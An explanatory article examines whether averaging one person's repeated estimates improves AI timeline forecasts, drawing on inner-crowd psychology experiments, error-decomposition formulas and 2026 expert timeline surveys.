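# Can Experts Improve Their AI Timeline Forecasts by Averaging Their Own Repeated Judgments?

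## What would it mean to average your own AI timeline forecasts?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated capability, such as doing every job a person can do. It may be a single year or a probability for each year. Governments and companies plan around such forecasts, but forecasters often disagree by decades. Psychologists have found that when someone estimates the same quantity twice, the average of the two answers is often slightly closer to the truth than the first answer alone. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI timelines, so the case for or against it rests on experiments with other questions and on the record of AI forecasts so far.

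Suppose a colleague asks an expert in January for the year by which there is a 50% chance of human-level AI, and the expert says 2036. In June the colleague asks again and the expert says 2030. Is the average, 2033, a better forecast than either answer?

Whether averaging helps depends on why the answer changed. If the expert was in a more doubtful mood in January, or read the question a little differently, each answer contains some random error, and averaging cancels part of it. If the expert learned something important in March, the January answer is out of date, and averaging pulls the June answer back towards it.

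Real revisions usually mix new evidence with passing impressions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists two forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in a review of older timelines. Cotra's model, which starts from the amount of computation it took evolution to produce human brains, had a median of 2052. Two years later, Cotra's own median was 2040. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes a more recent revision by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios and forecasts. In three months, Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from new measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. Kokotajlo had also lowered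 the task length required to reach that point, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one, because a new model seemed so impressive. Averaging the two dates, to about early 2029, would discard some of the information from the measurements, but it might also correct for a passing impression of one model.

### What a timeline forecast contains

A usable forecast starts with a definition of the capability, followed by three numbers. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the years by which the forecaster puts the chance that it has happened at 10% and 90%, and the distance between them shows how unsure the forecaster is.

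Some people also think the event may never happen. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an old survey, with an answer scale that begins at 2012, in which respondents gave a year for each of the three probabilities. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". For the 50% question, the median answer was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because some respondents chose very distant years. The same can happen when one person averages their own dates, since a single distant year can dominate the average and "never" can't be included in it.

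A more recent survey handles "never" by splitting the question. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel in spring 2026 for the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100, and then for the year, assuming that it would. The median expert gave 80%, and the median year was 2050. A person who held exactly these views would give AGI by 2050 a chance of half of 80%, or 40%. Their ordinary median, the year by which they give AGI a 50% chance, would be about 2057, using the experts' 75% point of 2065. If they answered the split question in January and the plain one in June, their forecast would seem to have moved by seven years even though they had not changed their mind.

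Definitions can shift the date much further. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. This is odd because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do all tasks should be able to do all occupations. Grace and colleagues were not certain what causes the gap. It may be a framing effect, a change in the answer caused only by how the question is asked. But the people asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers individually, which may have made full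 automation seem harder. They may also have pictured robots, or companies replacing their staff, although the question was about feasibility.

The form of the answer also affects the forecast. Half the researchers gave the number of years until there was a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of the event happening, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed points such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For the tasks question, the 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. Grace and colleagues did not know which form is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

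Other definitions leave out physical work. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a group of forecasters whose median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, these were mostly junior AI professionals, and 90% of them expected it by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI also covers only non-physical work, but it adds a cost limit. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because "human-level AI" can refer to different events, an expert who averages two dates for it should first check that both use the same definition.

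### From an ox to a crowd in one mind

The idea of averaging guesses goes back to a livestock fair in 1906, where visitors guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter. The English scientist Francis Galton looked at 787 of their guesses. They varied widely, but their median was off by only 9 pounds, or 0.8%, because some people guessed too high and others too low, and much of the error cancelled out.

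In *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd*, Herzog and Hertwig (2014) trace how psychologists moved from averaging many people's judgments to averaging one person's repeated judgments. In the 1930s, J. Stroop asked people to rank identical-looking weights by heaviness, and had some of them do it up to 50 times. Averages of one person's rankings improved as quickly as averages of different people's rankings. Because the weights looked the same, nobody could remember their previous order, and each attempt brought new errors. Someone forecasting AI timelines can hardly meet that condition, because a person who published a forecast of 2036 in January will still remember it in June.

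A homeowner planning a new kitchen might guess on Sunday that the work will take eight weeks and on Thursday, having forgotten the first guess, that it will take eleven. Psychologists call these two guesses an inner crowd, meaning several estimates of one quantity by the same person. If the owner's partner and a neighbour also guess, the three people's estimates form an outer crowd, meaning estimates of one quantity by different people.

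Noise is the part of a person's error that changes each time they are asked. The owner guessed lower on Sunday after lunch with a friend whose kitchen went smoothly, and by Thursday the effect had worn off. Personal bias is the part that stays the same each time but differs from person to person. The owner is optimistic about building work and always guesses a few weeks too low, while the neighbour always expects the worst. Shared bias is the part everyone has in common. Nobody in the group knows that the tile supplier has a two-month backlog, so every guess is too low.

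Averaging the owner's own guesses can cancel some of the noise but not the optimism. Including the neighbour's guess also offsets some of the optimism, which fits Herzog and Hertwig's conclusion that asking another person is likely to help more than asking yourself again. Neither average corrects for the tiles. That kind of error is a real worry for AI forecasts, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly all forecasters had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

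### How forecasters keep score

The usual score for an estimate of a quantity such as a year is the squared error, which is the difference between the estimate and the true value, multiplied by itself. Lower scores are better. If human-level AI arrived in 2031, the January answer of 2036 would score 25, the June answer of 2030 would score 1, and their average, 2033, would score 4. The average would be worse than June's answer but far better than January's, and in June the expert has no sure way of knowing which answer is closer. Squaring also gives large errors more weight, so an error of ten years scores four times as much as an error of five. The mean squared error is the average of these scores over many estimates, and a short formula splits it into noise and bias.

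Probabilities need another measure, because an event either happens or does not. The standard one is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the expert sees a 30% chance that AI will reach some milestone before 2028. The score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it does and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

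One Brier score is weak evidence of skill, since even a good forecaster will see events they give a 30% chance happen about three times in ten. Telling skill from luck takes many questions. A full timeline forecast covers several, with a probability for the end of 2027, another for the end of 2028 and so on, but their outcomes aren't independent because they all concern the same event.

### Why AI timelines are a hard case

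Scoring a forecast requires knowing the true answer, and few are known for AI timelines. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. A weather forecaster can check today's forecast tomorrow, but an expert who says 2050 may wait 24 years to check theirs, and will have changed their mind many times by then.

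Experts also get lopsided feedback on their timeline forecasts. Until the milestone is reached, only early dates can be proved wrong, and a forecast of 2060 stays unscored however bad it is. Even once the milestone is reached, the exact year may be hard to determine, which is presumably why the Forecasting Research Institute tied its question to whether a majority of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute also asks nearer-term questions, such as the longest software task that an AI model will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. These questions do resolve and give experts some feedback, though not on when human-level AI will arrive.

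Forecasters also rely on largely the same evidence. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated after three months inside the AI company Anthropic that progress there was running at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, another forecast from the AI Futures Project, called METR's report the biggest reason for moving their dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also cited it in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, observed that many people were revising their timelines in response, and complained that they should have done much of this months earlier. If METR's estimate is too high, these forecasters will all be wrong in the same direction.

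Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different views on timelines, even when they agree on the definition. Some of that variation must come from stable differences in personal judgment, and some may be noise. A single round of forecasts cannot separate the two, because each person has answered only once.

### Where expert timelines stand in late 2026

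Forecast dates have moved much earlier over the year, in some cases within weeks. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as only slightly shorter than before. By 10 November, after the METR report, every forecaster on the team expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that stage, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Patel, who earlier in the year would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, now expects it by 2030.

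Others have moved less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who answered in April and May, before the METR report, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065, assuming it comes this century. The panel's superforecasters, chosen for their unusually accurate forecasts in past scored tournaments, had a median of 2047. On 27 November, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had a discussion, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation, a slightly different milestone, is 2040. Both also estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

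## Why can averaging two of your own guesses reduce error?

Averaging two of your own guesses cancels noise but neither kind of bias. In the kitchen example, suppose the work really takes 20 weeks, so the owner's guesses of eight and eleven weeks are 12 and 9 weeks too low. The tile backlog explains 8 weeks of each error, and the owner's optimism explains another 2.5. Noise lowered Sunday's guess by 1.5 weeks and raised Thursday's by the same amount, so it cancels in the average. The average, 9.5 weeks, is still 10.5 weeks too low because of the backlog and the optimism.

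### Splitting the error into three parts

The same split appears in the model that van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, used to analyse guessing competitions at a Dutch casino chain:

error = shared bias + personal bias + noise

Let s stand for the shared bias, p for the variance of the personal biases (the average of their squares, since their mean is zero) and a for the variance of the noise. In this model the three parts are unrelated, so a person with a large personal bias is no more likely than anyone else to have a large noise error in a given guess. The cross-products in the squared error therefore average to zero, and the mean squared error of a single guess is s² + p + a.

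Now take two guesses from the same person. Both contain the same shared bias and the same personal bias, so their average does too. The noise in the average is half the sum of two separate noises. Its square is a quarter of the first noise squared, plus the second noise squared, plus twice their product. Each square averages a, and the product averages zero if the noises are independent, which leaves 2a/4, or a/2. The same steps for t guesses give a/t, so the mean squared error is

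b + a/t, where b = s² + p

Rauhut and Lorenz (2011) also derive this curve in *The wisdom of crowds in one mind*. It flattens quickly, with a second guess removing half of the noise variance, a third another sixth and a fourth only a twelfth. The error never falls below b, however many guesses the person makes.

Different people have different personal biases, so averaging T people, with one guess each, shrinks both p and a:

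s² + (p + a)/T

Neither method reduces s². The table shows an example with a noise variance of 1 and a personal-bias variance of 2, first without shared bias and then with a shared bias of 2, which adds 4 to every score.

| Estimates in the average | Mean squared error, no shared bias | Mean squared error, shared bias of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One guess | 3 | 7 |
| Two guesses from one person | 2.5 | 6.5 |
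| Five guesses from one person | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Endless guesses from one person | 2 | 6 |
| One guess each from two people | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| One guess each from ten people | 0.3 | 4.3 |

Averaging in a second guess from the same person reduces the error by 0.5 in both columns, which is 17% of the total error without shared bias but only 7% with it.

### How many people is one person worth?

In the table, two people do better than one person guessing for ever. To find how many people it would take to match endless guesses from one person, set the two errors equal:

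s² + (p + a)/T = s² + p

The shared bias drops out, leaving T = 1 + a/p, where a is the noise variance and p is the personal-bias variance. In the example, T = 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, so the average of endless guesses from one person is more accurate than one person's single guess but less accurate than the average of two people's guesses. Two guesses from one person are worth one guess each from (p + a)/(p + a/2) = 1.2 people. The example uses variances of 1 for noise and 2 for personal bias because van Dolder and van den Assem found that personal bias varied about twice as much as noise.

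If personal bias and noise have equal variance, the rate is 2. If a person's answers never change, the rate is 1, and asking again doesn't help. A person with no stable bias could replace a crowd of any size by answering repeatedly, which is roughly what happened with Stroop's identical-looking weights.

The psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler had earlier proposed a simpler measure, in which each extra guess from oneself is worth a fixed fraction of a guess from someone else. Rauhut and Lorenz object that this implies a person who keeps guessing will eventually match an infinitely large crowd. That would require one person's guesses to vary more than the guesses of different people, which is implausible. Giving the individual a separate error floor, b, removes the problem, but it also makes the method look less powerful, because extra guesses soon stop helping.

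### Bracketing the truth

The formulas describe averages over many questions. On a single question, the benefit of averaging depends largely on whether the two guesses bracket the true value, meaning that one is too high and the other too low. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) illustrates this with a true value of 100. Estimates of 110 and 120 are off by 10 and 20, and their average, 115, is off by 15, which is also the expected error from picking one of the two at random. If the second estimate is 80 instead, the individual errors are still 10 and 20, but the average is 95 and its error is only 5.

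With squared errors, averaging two guesses beats picking one at random even when both fall on the same side of the truth, because squaring gives larger misses extra weight. If the truth is 100 and the guesses are 110 and 120, a random pick has an expected squared error of 250, while the average, 115, has a squared error of 225. The gain is much larger when the guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, found that many people believe the average of two judges' estimates will be no more accurate than the average judge.

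An expert deciding whether to make a second estimate needs to know if the average is likely to beat the first estimate, which is a harder test than beating one of the two picked at random. Suppose human-level AI will arrive in 2030 and the expert's first estimate is 2040, ten years too late. A second estimate of 2040 changes nothing. A second estimate of 2000 gives an average of 2020, ten years too early, so the error is the same size. Any second estimate between 2000 and 2040 gives an average closer to the truth than 2040. In general, averaging helps if the second estimate lies between the first estimate and a point three times as far from the truth on the other side. Herzog and Hertwig call this interval the gain range.

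The range of second estimates that reduce error gets narrower as the first estimate gets more accurate. For an expert whose first estimate is 2032, the range is only 2024 to 2032, so averaging in a second estimate of 2035 makes the forecast worse.

An expert forecasting an AI milestone in late 2026 will not name a year that has already passed. Suppose the milestone arrives in 2030 and the expert's first guess is 2040. A second guess of 2020 would cancel the error exactly, but the earliest realistic answer is 2027, which brings the average only to mid-2033. Averaging can still help a forecaster whose dates are much too late, but it can't remove the whole error if the milestone is close.

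The forecaster also doesn't know the true date, so can't tell whether a second estimate is in the range. If an expert says 2040 and later 2034, the average is 2037, which is more accurate than 2040 only if the milestone arrives before the middle of 2038. If it arrives in 2045, the first estimate was five years off and the average is eight years off.

People could also try to pick the better of their own estimates instead of averaging them. Herzog and Hertwig compared the two strategies for whole sets of answers. Averaging is more accurate than even always identifying and choosing the better set if the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth often enough, but choosing is more accurate if that rarely happens and one set is clearly better.

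### When the two errors resemble each other

How often two estimates bracket the truth depends largely on how closely their errors are related. For two equally accurate estimates, each with error variance V and a correlation of r between the errors, the variance of the average is

V × (1 + r)/2

If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging two guesses halves the variance. At a correlation of 0.5 the reduction is 25%, and at 0.8 it is 10%. Van Dolder and van den Assem measured correlations of about 0.5 between guesses made several weeks apart and about 0.8 between guesses made at the same time. Averaging does not reduce any bias the guesses share.

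This is the earlier decomposition in another form. The correlation between one person's guesses is the share of their variance that comes from personal bias, p/(p + a). In the worked example that share is 2/3, and the formula gives 3 × (1 + 2/3)/2 = 2.5, as before. Averaging unlimited guesses from one person reduces error as much as averaging one guess each from several people, where the number of people is 1 divided by the correlation. That number is 2 when the correlation is 0.5 and 1.25 when it is 0.8.

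Guesses made close together share more than personal bias, because the passing mood that shaped one also shapes the next. Van Dolder and van den Assem account for this by assuming that part of the noise carries over and fades with time. If 60% of the noise variance in the worked example carries over between two guesses made on the same afternoon, averaging them reduces the error from 3 to 2.8 instead of 2.5.

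*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the formula for any number of judges and shows how quickly the benefit of adding judges shrinks. If twelve judges have personal biases with a correlation of 0.9, averaging their judgments reduces that bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. The noise falls to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel's answers become far more stable but not much less biased. Averaging twelve of one's own timelines doesn't reduce personal bias at all, because the bias is identical in each of them. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) also found that the value of adding sources can drop very rapidly when the sources depend on one another.

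The errors in two guesses can also be negatively correlated, and then averaging helps more than it does with independent errors. At a correlation of −0.5, the variance falls to a quarter of that of a single guess. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) concludes that the best judge to add to a group is the one who differs most from the others, which can justify adding someone less skilled. For one person, this would mean looking for a second estimate whose error tends to run the opposite way, instead of just guessing again.

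A plain average gives both guesses the same weight, even though a hurried second guess might be worse than a careful first one. *Error estimation and reduction with cross correlations* (2010) gives the variance for any pair of weights. With equal weights and independent errors, the average beats the first guess only if the second guess's typical error (the square root of its mean squared error) is less than 73% larger than the first's. This limit falls to 30% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 11% at 0.8. Errors are likely to be highly correlated when someone guesses again right away, so a second guess that is only slightly less accurate can make the average worse than the first guess alone.

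Equal weights can also be wrong because the best weighted average may fall outside the range of the two guesses. For the expert who said 2036 in January and 2030 in June, if the January answer has twice the typical error and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best weighted average is 2028. With such a high correlation, the two errors probably point the same way and January's is probably the larger, so the gap between the answers suggests that both are too late. Nobody forecasting AI knows these numbers well enough to rely on that calculation, but it shows that the equal-weight average, 2033, is not automatically the cautious choice.

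### Why more disagreement does not always help

The diversity prediction theorem states that the squared error of a crowd's average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their diversity, which is the average squared distance between the estimates and their mean. This seems to imply that disagreement improves accuracy.

If the milestone arrives in 2031, the expert's guesses of 2036 and 2030 have squared errors of 25 and 1, which average 13. Each guess is three years from their mean, 2033, so the diversity is 3², or 9. By the theorem, the squared error of the mean is 13 − 9 = 4, which matches the direct calculation, (2033 − 2031)² = 4. The theorem holds exactly for any set of numbers, whether they come from several people or from one.

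This also holds for probabilities, as *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) explains for yes-or-no questions. If an expert gives a milestone a 30% chance in January and a 50% chance in June, and it happens, the Brier scores are 0.49 and 0.25, which average 0.37. The averaged forecast of 40% scores 0.36. The difference of 0.01 is the diversity.

Because diversity can't be negative, the average's score is never worse than the mean score of the estimates in it. The average can still be worse than one of those estimates, as 2033 is worse than June's answer.

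Making the second estimate more different from the first can increase the error of their average, because changing an estimate changes both terms of the formula. If the January answer had been 2042 instead of 2036, the diversity would have risen from 9 to 36, but the average squared error would have risen from 13 to 61, so the squared error of the average would have risen from 4 to 25. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a similar example in which diversity more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold. Romaniega criticises Scott Page, who popularised the theorem, for suggesting in a lecture that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its members think alike. A large collective error means only that the average individual error is much larger than the diversity, which can also be large. Romaniega acknowledges that Page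 gets this right elsewhere.

Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined professional economists' survey forecasts of American gross domestic product between 1968 and 2019. When the economists disagreed more, their average forecast tended to be less accurate. The correlation was 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four quarters ahead. This does not contradict the theorem, because individual errors rose along with the disagreement. Reia and Fontanari suggest that difficult forecasts tend to have a larger spread.

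Across 8,650 forecasts of ten indicators, the average beat most of the individual economists only about two-thirds of the time. In one case, 85% of the economists did better than their average because four of the 39 were far off. The theorem compares the average with the mean of the individual scores, and a few very bad guesses can inflate that mean. One extreme date among an expert's own AI timeline guesses could do the same, and the expert might do better with one of the less extreme guesses than with the average.

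Disagreement between estimates helps if the individual estimates are no less accurate as a result. An expert who wants to benefit from a second estimate therefore needs one that differs from the first and is about as accurate.

### Drawing a new guess or choosing a direction

Whether a second estimate meets that condition depends on how the person produces it. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) illustrates this with Sally, an imaginary person who estimates what percentage of people in a survey prefer psychology to economics. The true answer is 55%, and Sally's guesses centre on it with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Her first guess is 62%.

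If Sally answers afresh, her second guess comes from the same spread of possible answers, centred on 55%. Gaertig and Simmons call this resampling. Her first guess was high, so her second is likely to be lower, even if she doesn't realise that 62% was too high. The average of the two guesses is more accurate than the first in 64% of cases.

Sally might instead start from 62% and ask whether it was too high or too low. If she can't tell, she picks a direction at random, and her second guess comes from a distribution centred on 62%. It moves the right way only half the time, and sometimes it moves too far, so the chance that the average beats the first guess is 44%. Both percentages are Gaertig and Simmons's published figures, which probably cover many possible first guesses. For a first guess of exactly 62%, the chances work out at about 74% and 50%.

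The two methods also differ in mean squared error. Over many first guesses, Sally's error has a variance of 100. Averaging two fresh draws reduces it to 50. Averaging a first guess with a random step away from it, with the same 10-point spread, raises it to 125, because the step adds new noise and cancels none of the old. So an expert who says 2036, feels unsure, picks 2031 for no particular reason, and averages the two has probably made the forecast slightly worse.

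Gaertig and Simmons note that resampling usually helps even if your beliefs centre two standard deviations away from the correct answer, although the gain is then small compared with the total error. If Sally's guesses centred on 75%, the mean squared error of one guess would be 500 (400 from the misplaced centre and 100 from noise), and averaging two would reduce it to 450.

It isn't clear that people resample from the same beliefs each time they guess. Rauhut and Lorenz asked students for five estimates in a row and found that on some questions the average became less accurate as more guesses went into it. Independent draws from the same beliefs can't produce that pattern. Rauhut and Lorenz suggest that people may talk themselves into their initial answer or make wilder and wilder guesses.

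Choosing a direction can also help. Someone who asks whether their first estimate was too high may notice a mistake, such as a forgotten step, and correct it. The second estimate is then better than a fresh draw would have been, because it accounts for something the first one missed.

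## Does asking yourself the same question again improve accuracy?

Asking yourself the same question again and averaging your answers usually improves accuracy, but only a little. When researchers ask people the same question twice, the average of the two answers tends to have a lower squared error than the first answer, in most studies by 2% to 21%. The gain depends on the kind of question and perhaps on how long people wait before answering again. For some questions there is no gain.

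### Eight questions, asked twice

In 2008, Vul and Pashler published the experiment that revived this line of research. They asked volunteers on the internet eight questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States (about 30%) and how much of its own oil Saudi Arabia consumes (about 19%). The volunteers did not know that they would be asked the questions again. Vul and Pashler asked 255 of them for a second, different guess on every question as soon as they had finished, and asked another 173 three weeks later.

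Averaging two guesses improved accuracy in both groups. Among people who guessed again immediately, the mean squared error fell 8%, from 555 for the first guess to 508 for the average. Among those who waited three weeks, it fell 18%, from 542 to 447. The typical miss (the square root of this error) shrank from 23.6 to 22.5 percentage points in the first group and from 23.3 to 21.1 in the second. By the measure in the previous section, averaging one person's two guesses was as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.11 people when that person guessed twice in a row, and from 1.32 people when the guesses were three weeks apart.

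The second guesses were worse than the first, with an error of 638 compared with 610. If the volunteers had looked up the answers in the meantime, their second guesses should have been better.

### What the replication found about waiting

Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), after publicly registering their sample sizes and analyses. They translated the eight questions into Dutch, updated the answers and tested psychology students in Leuven. In the final sample, 471 students guessed again immediately and 140 did so three weeks later. In both groups, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, so the basic effect replicated.

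They also collected two earlier attempts to repeat the immediate version, one by Hourihan and Benjamin and an unpublished one by Banker and McCoy. Both found smaller gains, and the gain in the unpublished one was not statistically significant.

| Experiment | Time between guesses | Error of first guess | Error of average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | None | 555 | 508 | 8% |
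| Hourihan and Benjamin | None | 502 | 484 | 4% |
| Banker and McCoy | None | 463 | 452 | 2% |
| Steegen and colleagues | None | 589 | 541 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler | Three weeks | 542 | 447 | 18% |
| Steegen and colleagues | Three weeks | 517 | 467 | 10% |

Later papers disagree about whether the replication confirmed the benefit of waiting. Van Dolder and van den Assem write that it did not. Herzog and Hertwig, whose review came out a few months after the replication, still recommend waiting, based on the original experiment. The replication's results were mixed. Compared with the first guess, averaging reduced the error by 48 points when students guessed again at once and by 50 points after three weeks, which is practically the same. Compared with the second guess, it reduced the error by 73 points at once and by 121 after three weeks. This difference was significant, but Steegen and colleagues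 had not planned that comparison, and the difference was not significant when they ran it on Vul and Pashler's raw data. They concluded that the question needed more research.

The published averages suggest an explanation. Leuven students who waited three weeks gave second guesses that differed more from their first, which makes averaging more useful, but the error of those second guesses was 14% higher than that of the first, compared with 4% higher for students who answered again at once. Relative to the mean error of the two guesses, averaging reduced error by 10% for students who answered again at once and by 16% for those who waited. The same calculation for Vul and Pashler's experiment gives 15% and 22%. So waiting seems to have helped in both experiments when averaging is compared with picking one of the two guesses at random, but not in the Leuven replication when it is compared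 with using the first guess.

Steegen and colleagues also recruited the two groups separately, so the groups differed in more than the delay. The students who guessed again immediately worked in a supervised computer room for course credit. The delayed group answered online for a chance to win cinema tickets, was almost three years older on average, and included only people who came back for the second session.

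### 1.2 million guesses at a casino

A much larger set of repeated guesses comes from the Dutch casino contests. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, Holland Casino gave every visitor a code that let them guess how many objects were in a transparent container. The closest guess won €100,000. Players made about 1.2 million guesses, and roughly 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

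Some guesses were far too high, so van Dolder and van den Assem divided each guess by the true number and took the logarithm. On this scale, a guess of twice the true number is as large an error as a guess of half. If these are natural logarithms, the first-guess error of 3.12 in 2013 means that players were typically wrong by a factor of almost six. Averaging their first two guesses reduced that to just under five.

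| Year | True number | Error of first guess | Error of second guess | Error of average | Reduction from first | Reduction from second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 12,564 | 3.12 | 2.73 | 2.47 | 21% | 10% |
| 2014 | 23,363 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 2.50 | 19% | 10% |
| 2015 | 22,186 | 3.45 | 3.30 | 2.96 | 14% | 10% |

Unlike the volunteers with the eight questions, casino players were more accurate on their second guess than on their first. They could look at the container again, think of a better way to count, or ask a friend. Part of the 21% reduction in 2013 therefore comes from learning, and a player could have gotten more than half of it by using only the second guess.

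To separate learning from averaging, van Dolder and van den Assem shuffled the order of each player's first five or ten guesses. After shuffling, later guesses are no better on average than earlier ones, so any drop in error as more guesses are averaged must come from the averaging itself. In the original order, the average of five guesses from one player was as accurate as the average of one guess each from 1.44 to 1.66 players, depending on the year and the sample. Ten guesses were as accurate as one guess each from 1.63 to 1.96 players. After shuffling, these figures fell to between 1.34 and 1.41 for five guesses and between 1.43 and 1.49 for ten. Averaging ten guesses from one player was therefore less accurate than averaging one guess each from two players.

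Every player saw the same container, which limited how much their personal biases could differ. Van Dolder and van den Assem expect that people in many other settings differ more in what they know and assume, which would make averaging one's own guesses even less useful compared with asking someone else. AI timelines seem to be such a setting, because experts with the same data can make very different forecasts.

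### Waiting in the casino data

The casino's players could enter up to five guesses at once or come back weeks later. As the time between a player's first two guesses grew, the correlation between them fell from above 0.8 to about 0.5, the share of pairs with one guess above the true number and one below it rose from about 15% to more than 25%, and the average accuracy gain rose from 16–18% to about 30%.

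These gains look larger than those in the table for two reasons. Van Dolder and van den Assem compared the error of the averaged guess with the mean error of the two guesses, which it can never exceed. They also calculated the percentage gain for each player before averaging across players, so a player who was nearly right counted as much as one who was wrong by a factor of ten. When all players' errors are pooled first, the gain over the mean error of the two guesses is 12% to 16%.

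The part of the correlation that depends on the delay halved about every eight days, which leaves around 9% of it after four weeks. Waiting longer than about a month would therefore add little. Making more guesses can also make up for a shorter wait. Five guesses made within about half a day of each other were roughly as good as two made more than six days apart, or better.

Players chose their own delays, though, so we can't be sure that waiting caused the larger gains. Someone who enters five numbers at one terminal may be spreading bets around a single estimate, while someone who returns after a month may be a regular making a fresh estimate. The pattern was similar in all three years, but the same kinds of people may have chosen the same delays each time.

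Two recent experiments, in which the researchers set the delay between judgments, found no clear benefit from a longer delay. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) showed people 80 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person, on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". In the first experiment, 113 people took the whole test three times in one sitting. In the second, 83 people took it once a week for three weeks. The score was roughly the chance that someone rates a matching pair as more alike than a non-matching one. Averaging two of a person's own ratings raised the score by 5.0% in the first experiment and 5.9% in the second, and averaging three raised it by 7.0% and 7.9%. The differences between the experiments were not statistically significant.

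Waiting a week may have added so little because people's ratings already varied within minutes. In the single sitting, participants got about 81% of the pairs right in each round, but only 65.5% right in all three. With 80 similar pairs, they could hardly remember their earlier answers. This fits Herzog and Hertwig's review, which reports that people with a lower working memory span gain more from averaging their own guesses.

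Waiting before asking again probably matters most when people would otherwise remember their first answer. But Carragher and Hancock doubt that a delay would help someone who has spent hours or days on a single pair of photographs, because that person would probably give the same answer again. An expert who has publicly defended a date for human-level AI is in a similar position.

### Questions where the gain disappears

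*Repeated judgment sampling* (Müller-Trede, 2011) tested whether the effect of asking again depends on the kind of question. Students in Barcelona answered twenty questions about the years of historical events, twenty about percentages, and twenty general numerical questions, such as the average depth of the Mediterranean or the number of Zara shops in the city. After an unrelated task, they answered all sixty again and were told to consider why their first answers might be wrong.

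Averaging a student's two answers reduced the typical error by about 3% for years and 5% for percentages. For the general numerical questions, the reduction was under 1% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Averaging with another student's answer would have reduced the error by roughly 9% for years, 15% for percentages and 13% for the general numerical questions.

Years and percentages have natural limits, and Müller-Trede suspected that this was why averaging helped on those questions, so he gave some of the students a highest and lowest possible answer for every question. This made their first answers to the numerical questions much more accurate, but averaging each student's two answers still didn't help. Müller-Trede also suggests that people change their answers because they remember more relevant facts, which someone who knows nothing about the subject can't do.

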